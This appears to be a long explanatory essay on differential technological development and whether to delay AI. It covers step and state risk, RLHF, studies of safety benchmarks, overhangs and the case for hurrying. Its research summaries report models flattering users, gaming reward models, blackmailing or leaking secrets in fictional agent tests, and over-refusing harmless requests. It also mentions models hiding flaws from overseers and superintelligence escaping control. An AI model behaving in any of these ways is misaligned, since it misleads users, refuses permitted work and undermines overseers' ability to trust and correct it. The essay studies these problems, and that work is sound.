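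The methods available in the third step vary in strength. Since 1996, American law has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private investors and several states paid for it instead. The effects of secrecy last longer. American officials can order an inventor to keep a patent secret, and Sandberg reports that these orders have reduced later inventions even after officials lifted them. Regulators can also target something a technology depends on, as Congress did in 2006 when it stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Gamblers could get around the rule, but no large American market developed.

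Governments and companies sped up the development of solar power, a protective technology, by continuing to pay for it while it was uncompetitive. The price of a solar panel fell by about 20 per cent each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 per cent. Early spending therefore made cheaper panels available sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a contest with a rival.

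The fourth step is the easiest to neglect. Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away and the protection against it is 15 years away. A programme that delivers the protection in 12 years has made great progress, but the danger still arrives first. If regulation also delays the danger by three years, the protection arrives a year before it. People who run such a programme therefore need to report the expected gap between the two arrival dates, not just how much protective research they paid for.

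### Safety, defence and substitutes

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into the academic study of responsible innovation, which had mostly looked at one technology at a time. They proposed managing technologies as a group, since some reduce the risks of others. They separate technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it:

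- Risk-increasing technologies make a disaster more likely or more severe. An example is a method for making a dangerous virus more contagious.
- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that stop anyone without a code from using them.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. A vaccine protects people from an engineered virus without changing the virus.
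- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The boundaries between safety, defensive and substitute technologies are loose. Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, classes seat belts and airbags as defensive, although carmakers build them into the car. It is more useful to distinguish the categories by who has to cooperate. A safety technology works only if the owner of the dangerous technology uses it properly. American officers resented the locks on their weapons, and Sandberg notes that they may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. People can often adopt a defence without the attacker's help. A substitute works only if the dangerous technology's customers switch to it.

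AI has examples of safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Alignment research is a safety technology, so it doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. Fixing security flaws in a hospital's computers is a defensive measure that the hospital can take regardless of what AI companies do. A narrow system that designs drugs could be a substitute for a superintelligence that designs drugs and does much else.

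Protective work also has the advantage that a single funder who recognises a good project can get it built. If ten funders each have only a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good protective project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 89 per cent. Slowing a dangerous technology usually requires nearly everyone to agree, because one developer who misjudges a harmful project can do the damage alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

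### State risk and step risk

While a technology is slowed to wait for a protection, other things can go wrong. Bostrom therefore distinguished two kinds of risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, and it accumulates over time. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that one will hit them. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and the total risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The move to superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

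Imagine a dangerous step with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, or 5 per cent if people have a certain protection first. Until they take the step, they face a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and taking it safely ends that risk. If they wait *t* years for the protection, their chance of survival is 0.999^*t* × 0.95:

1. If they go ahead now, without the protection, they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving.
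2. If they wait ten years, they have a 99 per cent chance of surviving the wait, and then a 95 per cent chance of surviving the step. Together that gives about 94 per cent.
3. Waiting stops paying when 0.999^*t* × 0.95 falls to 0.90, which happens after ln(0.95/0.90) ÷ −ln(0.999), or about 54 years.

So 54 years is the longest anyone should be willing to wait for this protection. If it is ready after ten, waiting longer only adds risk. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

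| Step risk without and with the protection | Background risk per year | Survival if they go now | Survival after a ten-year wait | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | 0.1% | 90% | 94% | 54 years |
| 10%, 5% | 1% | 90% | 86% | 5 years |
| 10%, 9% | 0.1% | 90% | 90.1% | 11 years |
| 50%, 25% | 0.1% | 50% | 74% | 405 years |

The protection might also fail to arrive. In the original example, ten wasted years would reduce the chance of survival from 90 to about 89 per cent, while success would raise it to 94. Waiting therefore improves the overall chance of survival if the protection has more than about an 18 per cent chance of arriving.

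The example also assumes that the step gets no more dangerous during the wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warns that this could be false for AI. If chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, many more groups may be able to build a superintelligence afterward, including some that can't afford a safety team. He suggests that slowing hardware progress as well would avoid this.

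McAleese also made rough estimates for the real case. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. For state risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and climate change, he used estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. If those were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

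But the largest of Ord's other risks come from new technologies, especially engineered pandemics, and McAleese puts these at about 8 per cent over the century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1 per cent a year, close to the background rate in the example. On these figures, a delay of years or decades still looks worthwhile, but a delay of many centuries does not. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and Ord's are also judgements rather than measurements.

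Safety research will probably also slow down as researchers solve the easier problems. If the step risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every decade, each extra year of waiting reduces it by less than the year before. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to go ahead would be after about 28 years, when the chance of survival would be about 96 per cent. After that, another year of research would remove less risk than the wait would add.

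The same reasoning can favour developing a dangerous technology sooner. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them with other dangers. Suppose nanotechnology carries an 8 per cent risk and superintelligence 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90 per cent.

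That gain disappears if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above about 17 per cent, which is possible because hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. Nielsen adds that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped people build replicators more than it helped them build defences. McAleese prefers to slow nanotechnology and synthetic biology too, so that delaying AI doesn't leave people facing those technologies without AI's help.

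Bostrom later gave more weight to the danger from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He wonders whether the classification depends on which danger people are discussing at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Even so, he now thinks it plausible that people will need superintelligence to protect themselves.

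### What each version would slow

Other writers have kept Bostrom's idea of changing the order in which technologies are developed but disagreed about what to slow. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, proposed "differential intellectual progress", which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). They thought a good outcome from AI also depended on answering philosophical questions before anyone built it, such as how a machine should make decisions and what it should value. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, extended the idea by treating technology in general as risky on average, and suggested speeding up social science and cosmopolitanism relative to it.

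Ord's version is much less demanding. He wrote in *The Precipice* that preventing a risky technology may be too hard, but that people may be able to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted defences that don't require people to trust a central authority. Bostrom, by contrast, had listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it would help governments enforce rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, since governments can use it for tyranny. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when people are using them for defence.

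| Version | What it would speed up | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Beneficial technology, especially protections | Dangerous technology |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Research on making AI safe, including philosophy | Research on making AI more capable, relative to safety |
| Tomasik | Social science and cosmopolitanism | Technology in general, relative to wisdom |
| Ord | Protective technology | Nothing directly |
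| Buterin | Defences that don't concentrate power | The world's computing power, briefly, in an emergency |

The last entry comes from an essay Buterin published in January 2025. Although his version is named after acceleration, it includes a way to slow AI development. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, but if that weren't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

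Speeding up protections is politically easier than slowing dangers. Sandberg observes that a threatened cut to a research field usually meets strong resistance, while new money generates excitement. But acceleration is enough on its own only if the protection can arrive before the danger. In the example with dates 10 and 15 years away, even a very successful programme needed help from regulators.

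### What people built in 2025 and 2026

Some of the money has gone to projects that use Buterin's term for the idea. Entrepreneur First, a London company that invests in start-ups, runs a programme called def/acc for founders of companies that build defences. In January 2026, Buterin set aside about $45 million of his own cryptocurrency for secure, open software and hardware, to be spent over several years. The number of companies founded or dollars pledged is weak evidence of whether any protection will arrive before the danger it addresses.

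Some programmes that don't call themselves differential technological development have produced results that are easier to measure. In August 2025, the American military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results show that the tools work, but defenders may not be ahead, because attackers can search for flaws with similar tools.

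Two months later, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign known toxins, and that the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. They warned the suppliers before publishing, and an update then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data. This is the clearest recent case of people using a publication rule to change the order of developments, since the fix came out before the method for getting past the old software. But the updated software still misses some of those designs, and no supplier has to use it unless a law or a customer requires it.

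Anthropic's delay in November 2026 applied both halves of the principle on a small scale. The company held back a dangerous step, training, until its protective work on security and alignment met a higher standard. Outsiders can judge the result only if Anthropic publishes how far the work met that standard.

### Whether this is a moral refusal

Bostrom seems to have thought of differential technological development as a kind of relinquishment. His 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" placed it under the heading "Technological relinquishment", according to the outline *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*. The principle does ask people to forgo work because it is dangerous.

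Differential technological development judges work entirely by its effects. In 2002, Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for maximising the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. He allowed that other moral aims exist and that the rule isn't absolute. Anyone who follows it has a moral reason to delay a dangerous technology, but only as long as the delay lowers the risk. By this reasoning, George, the chemist who objected to weapons research, should probably take the job, since his replacement would work faster.

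Differential technological development does not address objections to superintelligence that are about something other than danger. Weizenbaum thought some tasks belonged to people even if a machine could do them safely, and a republican philosopher would object to rule by a machine even if it were kind. On Bostrom's principle, a safe and kind superintelligence counts as a protective technology, so people should want it sooner.

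Differential progress can also be wrong even when it reduces risk. Convergence Analysis gives the example of slowing a technology that is very slightly risky but would greatly improve the lives of people now alive.

In practice, delaying a technology may differ little from refusing it for a long time. If a halt is meant to end when a protection is ready, but nobody can find one, the halt could last for generations. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the journal version of the 2022 paper, suggests that it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" risk-increasing technologies, whereas the earlier version included only delay.

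If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people who never build superintelligence have a 90 per cent chance of surviving about 105 years, the same as their chance of surviving if they build it today without any protection. After that, on these numbers, permanent refusal is worse than having gone ahead recklessly at the start. This comparison assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk. If vaccines and arms control cut that risk to 0.01 per cent a year, people could refuse for more than a thousand years before they reached the same point.

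## When protective and dangerous research cannot be separated

Changing the order in which technologies arrive works only if people can slow the dangerous ones without also slowing the protective ones. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody can do this for long. He had worked on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and wrote the essay for *Fortune* at about the time he joined the US Atomic Energy Commission.

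### Lions and lambs

Von Neumann called the suppression of particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He gave four reasons:

1. The parts of technology and science are so intertwined that, in the long run, suppressing one would mean ending all technological progress.
2. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years, and a division of any field into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten.
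3. Harmful techniques have military uses, so whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. Only a worldwide authority could enforce one, and a world able to create that authority would already have solved its international problems.
4. Prohibiting invention goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. People would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

If he was right, Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment is hopeless too, since it needs the same line between useful and harmful work.

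Von Neumann's claim that only an end to all progress would be enough could be refuted by one harmful technology that people suppressed for a long time while closely related useful work continued. Human cloning fits this description. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby in nearly 30 years, but biologists still clone animals, and in 2013 a team in Oregon used the same basic technique to make human stem cells. Nuclear energy is a less clear example. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 5 per cent for a power station or about 90 per cent for a bomb, and inspectors have kept most countries from enriching it for bombs for decades. Von Neumann could answer that a few decades are not "the long run", but both separations have lasted longer than the ten years he allowed.

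His own main example was the climate. He expected people to control it within a few decades, with knowledge that would also be useful for climatic warfare. Meteorologists have learned a great deal since then, a 1977 treaty forbids hostile changes to the environment, and no country uses the climate as a weapon. This is weaker evidence against him, because controlling the weather precisely also turned out to be much harder than he thought.

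Von Neumann insisted that any separation of protective from dangerous research would have to last. A permanent ban does require this, but a delay requires separation only until the protection is ready. Clancy (2024) replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that several years of separation, which von Neumann seems to have thought feasible, could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

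To refute von Neumann's argument as applied to AI, someone would have to show that some research makes AI safer without making it much more capable, that people can recognise this research before they fund or publish it, and that they can restrict the rest without stopping AI altogether. The best-known technique to come out of alignment research is a discouraging first example.

### Training on human feedback

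A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If someone asks such a model a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way of making it do what people intend. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a version that trained simulated robots and video-game players from people's choices between pairs of short clips. They wanted a way to convey goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had trained its language model GPT-3 in three steps:

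1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score, *r*.
3. The first model answers new requests, and training shifts it towards answers with high scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

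The reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, and predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores 1 point higher and 88 per cent if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible, so nobody has to define a good answer.

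People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The trained models also made up facts less often. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. In November 2022, OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

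No rule could have allowed this technique's alignment benefit and forbidden its commercial one, because a model that does what its user intends is also what customers will pay for. In this case, von Neumann was right that useful and harmful techniques cannot be separated.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has done more good than harm. Christiano argued in 2023 that it probably had. He thought companies would have found other ways to make their models useful, since training them to imitate good answers already gets much of the benefit. He also thought that if safety researchers had avoided the technique, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. Working on it also gave researchers experience of real failures, such as models that learn to please the reward model without helping the user.

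Critics answer that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and a race between companies when very few people worked on safety. They also think the technique hides problems, because it rewards whatever people approve of, including flattery and persuasive mistakes. Some evidence suggests that chat training has drawbacks of this kind. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models were worse than models without that training at judging how likely their own answers were to be right.

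Christiano is probably right that somebody would soon have made chatbots useful, because there was so much money in it. But this only partly answers the critics, who object to how early it happened. Safety researchers lost little if the technique brought the boom forward by three months, but a serious amount if it was two years. Nobody can know which is closer.

### What safety benchmarks measure

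A developer who claims to have made a model safer usually cites a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted to know whether these benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the title of the study refers to. They proceeded as follows:

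1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models and served as each model's capability score.
3. They scored the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the numbers where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
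4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

The benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with general ability is hard to distinguish from another test of ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

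| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions (also used in research on supervising AI) | 0.78 |
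| Discrim-Eval | Treating age, gender and racial groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

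Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. One of these benchmarks was MT-Bench, which tests the quality that feedback training aims to improve. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on it than many chat models.

Small choices in scoring can change how strongly calibration appears to correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. A measure without that reward had a correlation of only 0.20.

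The negative figures are the most useful for choosing research. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more about weapons, so developers can't expect these problems to go away as models improve. A project that reduces flattery or weapons knowledge is more likely to change the order in which technologies develop than one that raises a model's ETHICS score.

However, the study compares models, whereas von Neumann's claim was about techniques. TruthfulQA scores may track capability because the benchmark mostly tests knowledge, in which case a better test could still separate honesty from capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve. That is sensible if larger models solve them in time, but models' grasp of ethics could improve every year and still lag behind their ability to do damage.

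Later work supports the general finding but revises the result on bias, which Ren and colleagues had thought mostly distinct from capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. In one popular bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

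Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by another language model ranked models similarly even when their subjects differed, so the way a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. A shared format could also explain part of the original correlation, since most of the capability benchmarks were multiple-choice, as were several of the safety benchmarks that correlated with them. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench is graded by a language model and still correlated with capability.

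Refusal is an exception. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency merely reflects general capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a study of 134 models and concludes that eight safety benchmarks measure three separate abilities. So a single "safety score" can rise because a model refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

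The evidence is less clear for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared up to 22 models. The more capable ones did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, for a total of 40. They describe all these results as exploratory.

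They also found scores that reward the wrong thing. On a benchmark for spotting unsafe behaviour, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark counts a harmful task as safely handled if the model attempts it and fails. The top-scoring model was one of the weakest of the 18 compared, and the score alone doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or failed at them.

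Researchers can separate some safety properties, such as resistance to jailbreaks, from capability, but they have to measure the separation each time. These cases are enough to reject the view that no safety research is separable. Such measurements don't help with research whose effects appear only years later.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Hughes's idea of technological momentum covers the difficulty of changing an established technology. Collingridge added that people don't know the harms early on, which means that acting early isn't a complete answer.

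In 2017, feedback training was a way to teach simulated robots, and hardly anyone could have predicted that it would lead to ChatGPT. By 2023, every leading AI developer used it. Informed people also disagree about whether young technologies are protective or dangerous. Nielsen has heard some people say that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they might help people keep up with AI, and others say they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people.

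Collingridge argued that people should stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For example, developers can release a system in stages, hospitals can keep a way of working without it, and legislators can write restrictions that expire unless renewed. Nielsen similarly wants independent people with different views to regularly reassess which work is protective, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

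This answer assumes that people will still be able to correct a mistake after they discover it, which they might not be if a superintelligence escaped human control. In that case the dilemma favours early restraint, because a government can lift a halt that proves unnecessary. Lifting it may be hard, since a refusal can become entrenched, as nuclear regulation did, but it would be far easier than regaining control of a superintelligence. People also know something about the risk in advance. The worry that they may be unable to control something much more intelligent than they are follows from what superintelligence is, even though nobody in 2017 could have predicted ChatGPT's sales.

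### The overhang

Another objection is that slowing part of AI development is possible but would backfire. Progress in AI depends on chips, algorithms and large training runs. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt that stopped only training runs, and the first run afterwards could use all the accumulated improvements. This unused potential is called an overhang.

Suppose the computation available for one training run doubles every year, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation can achieve. The effective size of the largest possible run then grows sixfold a year. After a three-year halt, the first new run could be 6^3, or 216, times as large as the last one. Without the halt, people would first have seen models 6 and 36 times as large, and could have learned from their failures. On the same assumptions, the largest possible run grows by about 23 per cent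 during Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026, which is too little to matter.

OpenAI used this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It preferred AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would leave less of an overhang. But a company worried about an overhang should also be reluctant to buy chips as fast as it can, because those chips would add to the overhang.

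The main reply is that developers would have reached 216 times in those three years anyway, so the halt doesn't make AI more capable on any given date. It removes the intermediate models and the warnings developers would have gotten from them, but it gives researchers three more years to work on safety with the models they have.

Less would also probably accumulate than the example assumes, because companies buy chips expecting to sell better models, and researchers test new algorithms by training models with them. If the halt also stopped the growth in computation, the jump would be 27-fold. If algorithms also improved at half their usual speed, multiplying efficiency by about 1.73 a year instead of 3, the jump would be about 5.2-fold.

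Governments could also end the halt gradually by limiting each year's largest training run to six times the size of the previous year's. If the limit held, the world would go through the same steps as without the halt, but three years later. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to a halt that governments lift on purpose, but a serious one if the halt might suddenly collapse, because every developer could then make the whole jump at once.

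### A test for a research project

Anyone deciding whether to fund or join a project can put these considerations together. They need rough estimates of four things:

- *R* is the risk that the project's protection would remove.
- *b* is the share of that protection that others would have supplied about as soon.
- *C* is the risk that comes with any capability the project adds.
- *a* is the share of that capability that others would have supplied about as soon.

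The project reduces risk overall if *R*(1 − *b*) is greater than *C*(1 − *a*). Researchers often account for *a* but forget *b*, saying that the dangerous capability was coming anyway without asking whether the protection was too. They also have a stake in the answer, so somebody else should make the estimates.

Take a team that builds a filter to catch attempts to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon. Larger models don't seem to resist such tricks better, so the protection is unlikely to arrive by itself. The team can test the filter on one fixed model, checking how many attacks it stops, how many harmless requests it blocks and whether the model's general ability changes. Suppose the filter removes 10 units of risk, but others would have supplied 40 per cent of that protection, so the project's own contribution is 6 units. The capability it adds creates 2 units of risk, half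 of which would have come anyway, so the project adds 1. The project is clearly worth doing. The main harm that is easy to miss is that a company might release a model it would otherwise have kept back because it has a good filter. That harm belongs in *C*, which would have to be six times as large to cancel the benefit.

Scalable oversight is much harder to judge. It aims to help people supervise AI whose work they can't fully check, for instance by training AI assistants to point out mistakes in long computer programs. The assistants might catch a model deliberately hiding a flaw, but they would also provide better training feedback, which would make the next model a better programmer. Ren and colleagues suspect that much of this research is ordinary capability work under another name. The benchmarks it has relied on, GPQA and QuALITY, can't show whether they are right, because scores on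 both track capability so closely.

If such a project also earns 6 units of credit but adds capability that carries 15 units of risk, it reduces risk only if others would have supplied more than 60 per cent of that capability about as soon. They might well have, since every company that sells a coding assistant wants to catch mistakes. But for the same reason, they might have supplied most of the protection too. If the share of protection they would have supplied, *b*, is 80 per cent instead of 40, the project earns only 2 units of credit, and the share of capability they would have supplied, *a*, has to be above about 87 per cent for the project to reduce risk.

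The researchers could improve the balance by changing the project to test the protection directly. They could plant flaws in programs, train a fixed model to conceal them, and measure how many more of the flaws people find with an assistant's help. They could then publish the results but withhold the method for using the assistant's criticisms to train a stronger model.

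## What holding back would cost

That test compares one danger with another, so a research project gets no credit for anything else a more capable AI might do, such as curing a disease. Opponents of relinquishment think this leaves out what matters most, because people whom superintelligence could have saved will die while others decide whether it is safe.

### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Some 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that regrows the neurons Alzheimer's patients have lost and restores old people to youthful health.

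Poverty would also last longer. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and much faster economic growth could help them sooner. Superintelligence might remove other dangers too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, lists five speakers who think it would deal with threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Others hope AI will carry life beyond Earth, so that no single disaster could end it.

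Most people think killing is worse than letting die, so failing to build a cure seems less bad than building something that might kill everyone. That distinction alone can't justify a ban on superintelligence, because a ban also stops others from trying to save people. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't excuse himself by saying that he merely failed to help, but he does have an excuse if the lifeguard was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. Whether a ban is wrong therefore depends partly on how dangerous it would be to build superintelligence. An engineer who only refuses to work on it doesn't stop anyone else, so the charge of preventing a rescue hardly applies to her.

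The accusation also assumes that people couldn't get the same benefits otherwise. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from about four in ten in 1990 to about one in ten today without superintelligence, and narrower AI might find many of the drugs. By forgoing superintelligence, people would therefore lose only the difference between what it would achieve and what they would achieve without it, though for ageing that difference could still be enormous.

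### Precaution and proaction

Regulators who don't know how dangerous something is can follow one of two rival principles. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments endorsed a mild form of the precautionary principle, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

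Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a replacement for the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. Under the principle, regulators should rely on the available science, not popular fears, and count the benefits people lose through a restriction as well as the harms it prevents. Any restriction should be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm.

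Each principle has cases that support it. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide because its maker had not shown it to be safe. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies, nearly all of them in other countries. More's supporters can point to the lack of early human challenge trials for covid vaccines.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because all of them carry risks. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but so might an engineered plague that only a superintelligence could have stopped. Applied to both threats, the principle forbids both building superintelligence and refusing to build it.

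More's principle avoids this contradiction by counting the dangers on both sides, but it relies on people learning from experiments. That works for a drug trial, which doctors can stop, but not for an experiment that might kill everyone. More's requirement that restrictions be proportionate also helps his opponents, since a one in ten chance of extinction would justify very severe restrictions. Anyone who accepts his principle still has to estimate the risk and decide how much each kind of loss matters.

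### Whose interests count

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considers the view that a happy life is equally valuable whenever it occurs, and that creating more such lives is good. He estimated that the stars of our local supercluster could support about 10^23 people at a time. Each second of delay in settling them therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use their resources for a billion years, a year's delay would waste a billionth of the total, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years. In practice, humanity could not wait that long. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would almost certainly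 be gone within ten thousand years. On this view, that background risk is the only important reason not to wait.

The answer is very different if only people who already exist count:

1. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive.
2. If superintelligence would end those deaths, a year's delay costs 0.75 per cent of people their lives.
3. A catastrophe would cost all of them their lives.
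4. So a year's delay pays only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points.

Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year is worth it if the risk is 20 per cent, because the wait cuts it by 2 points, but not if the risk is 5 per cent, because the cut is only half a point. A smaller cut would justify the wait if superintelligence prevented only some of the deaths. If it prevented half, a cut of 0.375 points would be enough.

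Many people hold a view somewhere in between. They care most about people alive now but would also think it terrible if humanity had no future. The same sum can include both concerns:

| How bad is the loss of all future generations? | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| It doesn't count | 0.75 points |
| As bad as the death of everyone alive | 0.375 points |
| Nine times as bad as that | 0.075 points |
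| Every future life counts as much as a present one | 0.0000001 points |

These disagreements can make safety research backfire. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. For example, a leader might be willing to launch a superintelligence as soon as the risk falls below 20 per cent. If researchers cut the risk from 25 per cent to 15, he launches it, and everyone faces a 15 per cent risk that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

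### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to an operation that might kill a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of the disease without it. He thinks this comparison is better than the one some critics make to Russian roulette.

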